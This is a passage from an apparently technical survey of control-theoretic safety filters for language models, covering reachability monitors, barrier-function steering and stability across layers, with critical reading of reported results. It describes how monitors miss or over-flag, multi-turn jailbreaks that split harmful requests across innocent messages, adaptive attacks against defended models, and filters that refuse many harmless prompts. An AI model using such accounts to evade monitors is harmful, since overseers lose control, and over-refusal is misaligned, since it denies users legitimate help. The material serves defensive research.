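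An equation in *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies this analysis to the internal states of a learned world model, relates V at one state to V at the next state s′:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions of V(s′) }.

For example, full braking from 11 metres and 6 metres per second leads to 7 metres and 4 metres per second, where V is 5. The margin at the starting state is 11, which is larger than 5, so V is 5 there too.

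A safety filter checks each proposed action against V. If the driver at 11 metres wants to hold 6 metres per second, the next state has V = −1, so the filter intervenes. A least-restrictive filter allows every action that keeps V at zero or above and otherwise applies the policy that maximises V, which here means braking to 4 metres per second. The driving filter in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) instead applies the admissible input closest to the driver's own. Slowing to about 5.67 metres per second would be just enough to keep V at zero, but that filter also limits how fast V may fall, a barrier-function condition covered in the next section. If V is exact, a car that starts outside the tube never hits the wall under either rule, because some action always keeps V at zero or above.

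An expected reward gives no such assurance, because good moments can make up for bad ones. Suppose a ten-token reply has a margin of 0.4 at nine tokens and −0.3 at the token that completes an insult. Its average margin is 0.33, which is higher than that of a reply with a margin of 0.2 throughout. Scoring each reply by its lowest margin reverses the ranking, because the first reply gets −0.3 and the second gets 0.2.

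When disturbances act on the system, the full theory also assumes they are as harmful as possible. The filter for walking robots in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) picks the input that keeps V highest under the most harmful disturbance. This assumption is too strong for sampled text. Sampling can in principle produce any text, so every state would lie in the tube unless the controller could ban tokens outright. A reachability analysis of text therefore has to remove the randomness or, like value-filtered decoding, work with a probability of failure.

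### BRT-Align

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) removes the randomness by assuming greedy decoding, so each state has only one successor. Its method, BRT-Align, uses the activation of the latest token at layer 20 as the state z. An exact state would also include what the network has stored about every earlier token, so it would grow with the text. A single vector is easier to handle, but two texts with the same z can continue differently.

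The margin comes from a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. If it gives the text so far a probability c of being offensive, then ℓ = 0.5 − c. A small network learns V from replies that the language model wrote to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm. Its training target is

V(z(t)) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z(t)) + γ·min{ ℓ(z(t)), V(z(t+1)) }, with γ = 0.99.

The discount factor γ makes repeated updates converge to a single solution, but it also means that a failure lowers the value less the further away it is. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the margin stays at 0.5 until an offensive ending takes it to −0.5. The value n tokens before the end is then 0.5 − 0.99ⁿ, which is positive when n is at least 69, so the monitor would rate the text as safe until that point. A simpler variant of BRT-Align skips the recursion and labels every partial reply with the margin of the finished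 one.

During generation, the filter does nothing while V(z) is above a threshold α. Otherwise it tries random vectors of length at most R and adds to z the one that gives the highest V. Random search is fast because it needs no gradients. On Llama2-7b, a reply took 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.8 seconds for RE-Control, the gradient-based method from the section on controlled decoding.

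### How many alarms are correct

Karnik and Bansal measured how often each monitor classified Llama2-7b's replies correctly. SAP, one of the baselines, encloses the activations of safe texts in a region with flat faces.

| Monitor | Unsafe replies classified correctly | Safe replies classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |
| BRT-Align with recursion | 98.5% | 75.0% |
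| BRT-Align with final labels | 96.0% | 84.0% |

SAP flagged nearly everything and RE-Control almost nothing. Such lopsided results may be due more to badly placed thresholds than to a lack of information in the two scores, so the comparison makes BRT-Align look somewhat better than it should.

The paper's own figures imply many false alarms, because most replies are safe. About 14% of Llama2-7b's replies to the BeaverTails test prompts were unsafe. Out of 1,000 replies, the version with recursion would flag 139 of the 141 unsafe ones, but also 215 of the 859 safe ones. Only about 39% of its alarms would be correct, and an operator who stopped the model at every alarm would cut off a quarter of all harmless replies. About half of the alarms from the version with final labels would be correct. On UltraSafety, a set of harmful instructions to which only 4% of Llama2-7b's replies were unsafe,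 just 14% of the alarms from the version with recursion would be correct if it flagged the same shares of safe and unsafe replies.

Karnik and Bansal report that the version with recursion flags harmful replies 7 to 10 tokens in advance. In one example, a story about a footballer ends in an insult, and the alarm goes off while the dialogue is still polite. However, their table of detection times shows only where in the reply the first alarm occurs, on average between the 7th and 12th token depending on the model. It doesn't show how many tokens separate the alarm from the offensive word.

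### What steering achieved

The next table covers only prompts to which the unsteered model gave an unsafe reply. It shows the share of replies that became safe and the coherence of the text, measured as the similarity between the prompt and reply embeddings. BRT-Align is the version with recursion.

| Model | Safe with RE-Control | Safe with BRT-Align | Coherence with RE-Control | Coherence with BRT-Align |
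|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33% | 85% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama2-7b | 48% | 73% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Ministral-8B | 38% | 69% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Falcon-7B | 17% | 54% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 67% | 0.53 | 0.49 |

BRT-Align produced more safe replies on every model but made replies somewhat less coherent. The same tweet classifier defined the margin and determined which replies counted as safe, so "safe" means only that the classifier didn't label the reply offensive. Nonsensical replies can therefore count as safe. For example, one steered reply avoided a violent scenario by asking how the reader would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm.

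Across safe and unsafe prompts together, the changes were much smaller. The share of safe replies from Llama2-7b rose from 90.1% to 95.9%, while coherence fell only from 0.617 to 0.605. For gpt-oss-20b, the share was already 98.1%, and steering raised it by 0.2 percentage points.

The search radius suggests that the corrections are not minimal, although Karnik and Bansal describe them that way. For Qwen2-1.5B they set R to 100, while the longest activation they measured at that layer had a length of 80. In a space of more than a thousand dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so if the program draws its vectors uniformly, almost every correction is longer than any activation the model normally produces. V is then applied to states unlike those in its training data.

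### Where the method departs from the theory

The theoretical value includes a maximum over policies, but the formula that trains BRT-Align does not, so the learned value estimates what happens if nobody intervenes. For the car, this is like assuming that the driver never brakes. With a horizon of 20 seconds, a car 100 metres from the wall at 6 metres per second would then have a negative value, even though the true tube begins 6 metres from the wall.

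This choice suits a monitor, since an operator wants to know where the model is heading. But a negative value then doesn't mean, as Karnik and Bansal say it does, that a harmful reply is inevitable, because a later correction might still prevent it. The filter also isn't least restrictive in the theoretical sense, because it intervenes in states that are still recoverable. The advantage of acting early is that if V were exact and a correction made it positive, the model would finish safely with no further help. But the random search may not find such a correction, and the filter then adds the best vector it has tried, even if V is still negative.

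The other difficulty is that V is a trained network with no bound on its error. If every estimate were within η of the true value, the filter could intervene whenever the estimate fell to η or below and never miss a state whose true value was zero or less. Without a bound, the threshold has to be tuned by experiment. Karnik and Bansal tried several values, compared safety, coherence and diversity, and chose α = 0 for Llama2-7b and 0.3 for Qwen2-1.5B. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) pairs learned filters with a statistical method that adjusts to observed errors. Such methods can limit how often a filter errs over a long run, but they can't certify that a particular state is safe.

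### Failure as an outcome in the world

A classifier can find offensive language by reading a reply, but the harm an agent does may not show in its text. "Steer left" is a good or disastrous instruction depending on where the obstacles are. Pandya and colleagues therefore define the margin by outcomes. For a car it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping assistant it is the budget minus the cart total.

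The guardrail, ReGuard, is a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. It reads a text description of the situation and learns Q(z, a), the worst future margin if the agent takes action a now and follows the best safe policy afterwards. Q supplies both parts of the filter. The sign of Q for the proposed action is the monitor, and the action with the highest Q is the fallback. Unlike BRT-Align's training formula, ReGuard's keeps the maximum over later actions, so Q approximates the value defined by the theory.

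In the driving test, a car moves at constant speed and the model chooses between left, straight and right every half second. The table shows results when each system made every decision itself.

| System | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
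| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The model in the third row started from the same kind of base model as ReGuard, but it was trained on another language model's assessments of whether each action was safe. Training on real outcomes worked much better. The GPT models were not trained for the task, and GPT-5 might have done better with more time to reason.

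ReGuard's monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. It rarely flags actions unnecessarily, but it flagged only 56% of the proposed actions after which the fallback failed. Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee.

### Why blocking an action is not enough

Most guardrails flag a bad output and block it. For comparison, Pandya and colleagues trained such a monitor, modelled on Llama Guard, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Paired with three driving models, it had the lowest failure rate, but only because blocking an action ended the simulation before the car could hit anything. A real car would have kept moving, and even in the simulation the monitor didn't help more cars reach the goal. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, although it was trained with only the smallest.

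Giving the blocking monitor a recovery policy barely helped, even when that policy was trained on the near-optimal driver's choices and reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone. A monitor that looks only one step ahead allows actions that take the car into the tube, and by the time it blocks one, no fallback can help. A monitor has to intervene while its own fallback can still succeed, so ReGuard learns the two together.

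The shopping test has the same structure. The agent must bring a cart below $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. Suppose one removal is left and the cart holds items costing $40, $30 and $15. Only removing the $40 item brings the total below $50. In one run, an untrained Llama model used its removals on cheaper items and ended over budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o, while the untrained Llama models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems with any confidence.

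In the third environment, the guardrail can only give advice. Another language model plays a human driver who reads the advice and steers. When ReGuard gave advice only at dangerous moments, the share of successful drives rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a simulated driver who ignored any advice that didn't sound urgent, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering choice, so this experiment tested persuasion more than judgement.

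All of this depends on a simulator that can play out an action's consequences thousands of times. Driving games and test shops have one, but many of the tasks people give to agents have no reliable simulator. Each trained guardrail also enforces one fixed definition of failure.

### Filtering a whole conversation

Some attackers spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat such a conversation as a path through a state space and try to stop it before it reaches a harmful reply. The user's messages are the disturbance, and the controller can act only by dropping a message before the model sees it.

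A pretrained network turns each message and reply into a vector. A second, small network keeps a state x of 768 numbers and updates it with every message u. A third predicts how a judge would rate the next reply on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is unsafe. The filter computes h(x, u), the predicted probability of a 5 minus that of the most likely safe rating, and drops the message if h(x, u) + η is zero or more. A larger threshold η makes the filter stricter. The filter doesn't need access to the language model's activations, so it also works with models that run on someone else's servers.

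Hu and colleagues call a state safe if h + η is negative for every reasonable message that could come next. They prove that replies remain safe throughout the conversation if the current state is safe and every reasonable message leads to another safe state. Nobody can list all reasonable messages, so a corollary assumes that the attacker's actual messages are the worst ones available, and the filter has to check only those. The result also assumes that the predicted ratings and the learned dynamics are correct, so it does not guarantee a safe reply to a message if the prediction for that message is wrong.

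Hu and colleagues trained the filter on conversations with GPT-3.5, but it also worked on other models. For GPT-4o, they measured the success rates of three automated attack methods, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU, and a conversation score out of 10.

| | No filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack method | 60.0% | 21.0% | 3.5% |
| Second attack method | 56.5% | 48.5% | 26.0% |
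| Third attack method | 72.5% | 64.5% | 32.5% |
| MMLU accuracy | 87.0% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Conversation score | 9.35 | 9.23 | 8.77 |

The strict setting blocks most attacks, but it also blocks many ordinary exam questions, which then count as wrong answers. Changing the threshold by only 0.001 lowered MMLU accuracy by 22 percentage points, so the filter must place many harmless questions close to the boundary. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to questions that arrive without any preceding conversation, and the filter degraded ordinary dialogue much less.

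Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested the filter on Llama 3.1 8B against seven attack methods. It lowered the attacks' average success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%, but the effect varied widely by method. Two methods fell to 7.5%, from 45.0% and 86.7%, while two others fell only from 90.8% to 85.8% and from 98.3% to 87.4%. The boundary the filter learned evidently fits some styles of attack but not others. Miah and colleagues' own defence trains the language model to weigh an innocent and a hostile reading of the whole conversation before each answer. It reduced the average to 14.5% and refused fewer harmless requests than the filter. Its training data included five of the seven methods, but it also beat the filter on the other two.

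Part of the difficulty may be how failure is defined. Hu and colleagues trained on ratings of single replies, so an attacker who collects harmless-looking pieces over many turns might never trigger a rating of 5. *One Turn Too Late* instead targets the earliest turn at which the next reply, combined with everything before it, would give the user enough to cause harm. To detect that turn, the state has to track what the earlier replies have supplied.

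## Barrier functions: keeping the state inside a safe set

The filters in the previous section estimate the worst outcome that could follow from each state, which requires a simulator or a network trained on many complete replies. A control barrier function replaces that estimate with a limit on how fast the current state may approach the edge of the safe set, and the limit tightens as the state gets closer. This limit is a hard constraint, which diffusion guidance with a finite reward cannot provide.

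### The condition and the filter

Let b(h) be a function of the state h that is non-negative inside the safe set and negative outside it. The controller lets b fall, but no faster than in proportion to its current value:

db/dt ≥ −α·b, with α > 0.

If b falls as fast as the condition allows, then b(t) = b(0)·exp(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Any slower fall leaves b higher, so a state that starts with b ≥ 0 keeps b ≥ 0, a property called forward invariance. Outside the safe set b is negative, so the same condition forces b to rise, and the violation shrinks at least as fast as exp(−αt).

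The function b is a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has an allowed input that satisfies the condition. For the car approaching a wall, the distance to the wall fails this test because at high speed even full braking can't slow the car quickly enough. Subtracting the stopping distance from the distance to the wall gives a function that passes.

A filter takes a proposed input u₀ and applies the closest input that meets the condition. If the input is simply the velocity of the state, dh/dt = u, then db/dt = ∇b·u and the filter has to

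minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇b·u + αb ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. With a single constraint, its solution is a formula:

u = u₀ + max(0, −(∇b·u₀ + αb))·∇b/‖∇b‖².

A barrier filter leaves an acceptable proposal unchanged and gives any other the smallest correction that makes it acceptable. LiSeCo's formula has the same geometry, but it limits the probe's reading, while a barrier filter limits how fast the reading may change. According to *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, engineers also use such filters to adjust the commands that a language model sends to a machine.

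Suppose the state is a single number h that must not exceed 1, so b = 1 − h. The state is at 0.2, where b = 0.8, and the model's next step would be 0.7. With α = 0.5, the condition is u ≤ 0.5·0.8, so the filter cuts the step to 0.4 and the state moves to 0.6. The next step can be at most 0.2, and if the state moves that far, the one after can be at most 0.1.

With α = 1.5, the filter would allow a step of up to 1.2, which takes the state to 1.4, well outside the safe set. In continuous time a large α is harmless, because the filter keeps reducing the speed as the state nears the edge. Text generation moves in whole tokens, with no chance to correct halfway. The discrete version of the condition is therefore

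b(next state) ≥ (1 − α)·b(current state), with α between 0 and 1.

If b is curved, the filter also has to evaluate b at the next state, because the linear estimate ∇b·u can be wrong over a whole step, even with a small α.

### CBF-LLM: a barrier on the text

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies the discrete condition to token probabilities. The state is the text so far, and b comes from a sentiment classifier: the probability that the text is positive, minus the larger of the probabilities that it is neutral or negative. The filter appends each candidate token to the text, scores the result and removes the token if the score falls too far. For example, if the text scores 0.6 and α = 0.3, the next text must score at least 0.42. At α = 1, the score only has to stay non-negative, which makes the filter an ordinary blacklist. At α = 0, the filter removes any token that lowers the score.

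Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, proved that renormalising the probabilities of the permitted tokens gives the lowest KL divergence from the base model's distribution of any distribution that includes only permitted tokens.

The text therefore stays positive by the classifier's standard if it starts that way and a permitted token always exists. The paper does not prove that one always exists. Value-filtered decoding guarantees a permitted token when its values are exact, but a sentiment score does not. The program works down the model's ranking until it has found 30 permitted tokens.

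They argue that a barrier should intervene less than a blacklist because it steers the text away from the edge of the safe set early. In the first test, Llama 3 8B continued one prompt 100 times. The blacklist rejected 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 for the barrier at α = 0.8 and 162 at α = 0.3. The second test used 50 prompts from Reddit, and another language model rated the results.

| Filter | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness |
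|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 |
| α = 1 (blacklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 |
| α = 0.8 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 |
| α = 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 |
| α = 0.4 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 |
| α = 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| α = 0 | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 |

The intermediate settings did not consistently outperform the blacklist here. At α = 0, where no token could make the text less positive, one continuation ended in a string of cheerful hashtags.

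The classifier was trained on whole texts, so it can misjudge unfinished ones. For example, if a sentence calls someone clumsy and then praises their ambition, the filter blocks it before it reaches the praise. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore added a version that samples several tokens at a time and checks only the end of each block, although the score can still drop below zero within a block. With blocks of three tokens and two candidates, this version produced only positive texts, while 30% of the texts from the block-wise control of Mudgal and colleagues were non-positive. With five candidates, both methods produced only positive texts. The comparison favors the filter because it keeps sampling until enough candidates pass.

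### SaP: a safe region with flat faces

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) places the constraint on the activations instead. Its method, SaP (Safety Polytope), is one of the monitors that Karnik and Bansal compared with BRT-Align. A small encoder turns the activation into a list of features f, which must satisfy several linear inequalities φ_k·f ≤ ξ_k. Each inequality defines a flat face, and the faces together enclose the safe region. Training needs only texts labelled safe or unsafe, and it pushes the safe ones inside every face and each unsafe one beyond at least one face. Chen and colleagues found that different faces came to respond to different kinds of harm.

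When an activation falls outside the region, SaP uses gradient descent at that token to search for a nearby activation inside it. SaP constrains the activation's position but not how fast the activation approaches a face of the region, so it is closer to LiSeCo with several probes than to a barrier filter. The polytopes reached 84 to 91% test accuracy on three models, while an ordinary neural network with as many parameters reached 88 to 97%.

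### BarrierSteer: learned barriers

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the flat faces with neural networks and the gradient descent with the closed formula. Its method, BarrierSteer, trains four networks b_k on activations from layer 20. Each token's activation gets the label of the whole response, so the harmless opening of a harmful response is labelled unsafe. The barriers therefore learn partly to predict whether a response will turn out to be harmful.

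During generation, BarrierSteer uses h_t − h_(t−1), the change in activation from the previous token to the newest one, as the proposed velocity. If every b_k is non-negative, it leaves h_t unchanged. Otherwise it solves the quadratic program with b and ∇b evaluated at h_t, and replaces h_t with h_(t−1) + u.

BarrierSteer's update differs from the standard filter's, as the one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the previous state was 0.2 and the model moves to 1.3, where b = −0.3. With α = 0.5, the condition becomes u ≤ −0.15. BarrierSteer adds this correction to the previous state, which gives 0.05, slightly further from the edge than before. A standard filter would have limited the step to 0.4 in advance. The proof of BarrierSteer's theorem uses a different update, which applies the correction to the violating state. That would take 1.3 to 1.15 and halve the violation. Tran and colleagues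 acknowledge that one update may not reach the safe set, and they claim no worst-case guarantee for the text.

To enforce several constraints at once, they merge them into one smooth barrier:

B = −(1/κ)·ln Σ exp(−κ·b_k).

B is never higher than the lowest b_k, so B ≥ 0 ensures that every constraint holds. A smaller κ makes B more conservative. For two barriers at 0.5 and 0.2, B is 0.195 when κ = 10 but −0.354 when κ = 1, so with κ = 1 a safe state is wrongly classified as a violation.

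The next table shows the average success rate of nine standard attack methods and the success rate of an adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Standard: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
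| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all of the standard attacks. Its training data included the same nine attack methods, but not the harmful requests used in the test. The results against the adaptive attack are less reliable than they look, because the paper gives α = 0.01 for this comparison, but the figures for every model except Qwen match its results for α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time on Ministral and 73% on Gemma, which is slightly higher than Gemma's rate with no defence.

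Steering mostly preserved ordinary performance. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU stayed within two points of the base model's, and refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most four points. The exception was Qwen's score on GSM8K arithmetic problems, which fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, and SaP caused a similar drop. Stronger steering on Qwen, with α raised to 1, reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts and its MMLU score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

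Tran and colleagues also used BarrierSteer's barriers on Gemma only to decide when to steer, and then applied a fixed vector instead of a state-dependent correction. The standard attacks still succeeded 18.2% of the time. Removing the activation's component along that vector instead gave a rate of 12.5%. BarrierSteer's rate was zero, so detection alone doesn't explain its result.

The evidence for merging barriers is weaker. The test used one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm, with α = 1 and κ = 0.01. Qwen's share of harmful replies fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14 merged. If all 14 barriers have the same value, the merged barrier B is ln(14)/0.01, or about 264, below that value. Unless the barriers' values run into the hundreds, a single violation triggers a very large correction. Tran and colleagues report no measure of ordinary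 performance for this setting.

BarrierSteer is also faster than SaP. A correction takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP with 100 gradient steps and 140 with one. The speedup is smaller for full generation, where a set of test replies took 39 seconds with BarrierSteer, 102 with SaP and 35 with no steering.

ODESteer, which did well on truthfulness in the comparison with Activation-LQR, is a related method. According to Tran and colleagues, it learns a ratio of two probability densities over activations and follows that ratio's gradient in small steps. They class it among methods that use a learned score as a direction to move in rather than as a constraint the activation must satisfy.

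### SafeDiffuser: barriers on denoising

In robot planning, the designer often knows the barrier exactly. A diffusion planner denoises a random path the way an image model denoises a random picture. *SafeDiffuser* (2023) applies control barrier functions along the denoising steps. The partly denoised path is the state, and b can be, for example, the distance between the path and an obstacle. The final state is the finished plan, so any guarantee about that state applies to the plan. *CoBL-Diffusion* (2024), which presents a related planner, credits SafeDiffuser with making the denoising process forward invariant.

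A random starting path usually runs through obstacles, so b begins below zero and forward invariance alone isn't enough. The standard condition then only shrinks the violation. With α = 5 and a run of length 1, a path that starts 1 metre inside an obstacle could still end 7 millimetres inside it. The filter has to make b rise faster or use a slightly smaller safe set. If the sampler adds noise, the filter must also act after the noise is added, because the noise could push the path back out of the safe set.

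A planner may produce a safe path that the robot can't follow. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) address this by adding model predictive control, which refines the path at every denoising step. Their method improved safety and task success over earlier planners in simulations of a robot arm with fixed and moving obstacles, and they also tested it on a physical arm.

### A barrier inside the transformer

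Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, model how a correction travels through the layers, which BarrierSteer leaves out. They treat depth as continuous time, so each token's activation moves along a smooth path determined by attention and the other operations in each layer. The controller sets the motion of one extra token at the start of the text. A classifier computes a toxicity score from the last token, which determines the next word, and the barrier function b is a threshold γ minus that score.

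The input can't change b directly. It moves the first token, attention then changes the velocity of the last token, and only after that does the toxicity score respond. An accelerator pedal likewise changes a car's speed at once but its position only later. The solution is a second-order barrier. Define

b₁ = db/dt + α·b,

and require db₁/dt ≥ −α₁·b₁. If b₁ starts non-negative, it stays so, which means that db/dt ≥ −αb, and b stays non-negative too. The starting state therefore has to be safe and must not be heading for the edge too quickly.

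Silvestre and colleagues prove that a suitable input always exists if the toxicity score has a non-zero gradient at the edge of the safe set and outside it, and if changes to the first token can push the last token in every direction. They also show that, at any given state, the second condition holds for almost every choice of attention weights. The proof expresses this condition as a determinant being non-zero. The determinant is an analytic function of the weights and isn't zero everywhere, so the set of weights that make it zero has zero volume.

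These assumptions hold for "almost every" choice of weights at a given state, but the exceptional weights can differ from state to state. By analogy, for any given state x, almost every weight p satisfies x ≠ p, yet every p fails at the state x = p. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) calls the assumptions mild, but a particular trained model still needs its own check over all the states it may visit. The first token's influence is also proportional to the last token's attention to it, so low attention requires a very large input. Silvestre and colleagues ran no experiments and left the design of the controller to others.

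### A clearance margin

A barrier function lets the state come arbitrarily close to the edge, where a small error is enough to push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, extend the transformer model with a margin ε and a higher target clearance c. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as b falls towards ε:

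V(b) = ln( b/(b − ε) ), with dV/dt ≤ −β·(V(b) − V(c)).

This condition forces b to rise whenever it is below c. With ε = 0.1, c = 0.3 and β = 2, a state at b = 0.2 must gain clearance at a rate of at least 0.115. Singh and colleagues prove that b never falls below its starting value or c, whichever is lower. If b starts below c, this result applies only if b is already rising fast enough.

The margin can absorb errors. The proof requires a smooth classifier, so a designer may have to replace the original with a smooth approximation. If their scores never differ by more than η, enforcing a margin ε on the approximation leaves a margin of at least ε − η on the original. Singh and colleagues also calculate a disturbance budget, the largest error in the applied input for which b is certain to stay above ε. It covers only errors that enter through the first token.

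They simulated a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle, and a single attention head, under adversarial disturbances. The first filter in the table is the barrier filter for the model of Silvestre and colleagues.

| | Barrier function | Barrier Lyapunov function |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the edge | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Crossed the edge, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Crossed the edge, disturbance up to 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
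| Crossed the edge, disturbance up to 0.2 | 78% | 65% |
| Average control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The extra clearance took 56 times as much control effort. In 1.3% of the undisturbed trials, b fell below the margin of 0.1, although the theorem rules this out. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the proof assumes that the input changes continuously, while the simulation updates it in steps.

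Their theorem assumes continuous depth, a smooth classifier and an input of unlimited size, and they write that "causal masking and sampling-based decoding of deployed LLMs are not modelled". Causal masking lets a token draw information only from earlier tokens. Silvestre and colleagues state that their own results hold under causal masking, which is plausible because the last token can still attend to the first.

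### What each filter assumes it can move

| Filter | What the controller changes | Where it reads b | Why a safe input should exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-LLM | Next-token probabilities | Text so far | Assumed |
| BarrierSteer | Activation at layer 20 | The same activation | The activation can move in any direction |
| Transformer filters | First token, at every depth | Last token, at every depth | Attention carries enough influence |

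BarrierSteer reads and changes the same vector, and it models the dynamics as dh/dt = u, which leaves out the network's own computation. Under this model, it can meet its constraint whenever the gradient of b isn't zero. But the remaining layers process the corrected activation before it affects the output, and Patrawala and colleagues found that layers often reverse part of what the previous layer added. The next token then brings a new activation, which BarrierSteer corrects only if it too violates a barrier.

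The filters of Silvestre and Singh take the layers into account, but each certificate covers only one pass through the network. It also constrains the last token's activation at every layer, although only the final layer's activation determines the next word, so the classifier has to score half-processed activations meaningfully. After each pass, the program adds a word to the text and starts again from a new state. The guarantee applies to the next word only if that state is safe and isn't approaching the edge of the safe set too fast. Neither paper proves that a safe pass leads to such a state, so the transformer filters lack the guarantee of recursive feasibility that a terminal set gives model predictive control.

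## Stability: whether disturbances die out across layers and tokens

A controller that keeps one forward pass close to its target still leaves a small error, which may change the text that the next pass starts from. Stability theory is the study of whether such errors fade, persist or grow. The outcome can differ between the layers of a single pass and the tokens of a whole reply.

### Three kinds of stability

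- Lyapunov stability: a state that starts close enough to an equilibrium (a state that the dynamics leave unchanged) stays close to it. Under x(t+1) = −x(t), a state that starts at 0.1 alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 forever, so the equilibrium at 0 is stable even though the error never fades.
- Contraction: the distance between any two trajectories shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. Under x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 3, states that start at 0 and 8 are 4 apart after one step and 2 apart after two, and both approach 6.
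- Input-to-state stability, the property in the PID theorem: the starting error fades, and a bounded disturbance leaves only a bounded error. Under x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + w(t), with w never larger than 0.1 in size, the error in the long run is at most 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

The usual proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is lowest at the equilibrium and never rises along a trajectory. For x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t), the function x² works because it falls to a quarter of its value at each step. Contraction is a stronger property that allows only one equilibrium.

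*Large Language Models in the Loop* applies input-to-state stability to machines that take their settings from a language model. A conventional controller runs the machine, and the analysis treats the language model's mistakes as disturbances. The survey calls the guarantee a design template rather than a theorem, because anyone who applies it must still show that their controller is stable and that large mistakes are unlikely.

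### Rank collapse across layers

Contraction is not always desirable. Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from several tokens, and repeated averaging makes the tokens more alike. Suppose two tokens hold the numbers 0 and 1, and each layer replaces each token's value with three quarters of that value plus a quarter of the other token's. The values become 0.25 and 0.75, then 0.375 and 0.625. After ten layers they differ by about 0.001, and the tokens are almost indistinguishable. This is called rank collapse because the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one.

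Averaging removes the differences between tokens but keeps what they have in common. In the example, adding 1 to both numbers raises both final values by 1, while adding 1 to only one of them raises both by 0.5. A steering vector added at every position would therefore remain after this kind of collapse.

Real transformers counteract averaging with a skip connection, which adds each layer's input back to its output. Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues (2024), in *Lambda-Skip Connections*, multiply that input by a number λ before adding it, and then scale each token's vector to length 1. They measure collapse by μ, the overall distance of the token vectors from their average. Their theorem guarantees that μ² keeps at least a fraction a of its value per layer if

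|λ| > √a·S·C/(1 − √a),

where S and C bound the sizes of the value matrices (which transform the information that tokens pass on) and the matrices of attention weights. The tokens must also differ enough at the start, and the required difference grows with the number of layers.

For a text of 128 tokens, C is √128, or about 11.3. With S = 1 and a = 0.9, λ would have to exceed 209, whereas an ordinary skip connection has λ = 1. Even then, the theorem would guarantee only that μ² stays at or above 8% of its starting value over 24 layers. Arangath Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that much smaller values of λ work in practice. They tested Mamba-2, which uses recurrence instead of attention, on 32 passages from Wikipedia. When they replaced its gating (a multiplicative form of skip connection) with an ordinary skip connection, the tokens collapsed. Larger values of |λ| prevented this, and so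 did the original gating.

### Clusters in idealised attention

A separate line of theory treats tokens as points on a sphere that attract one another through attention, with depth as time. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) proved that the points gather around limiting shapes when every layer has the same weights. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) surveys later results. In the simplest version of the model, with at least three dimensions, all tokens eventually merge into a single point from almost every starting arrangement.

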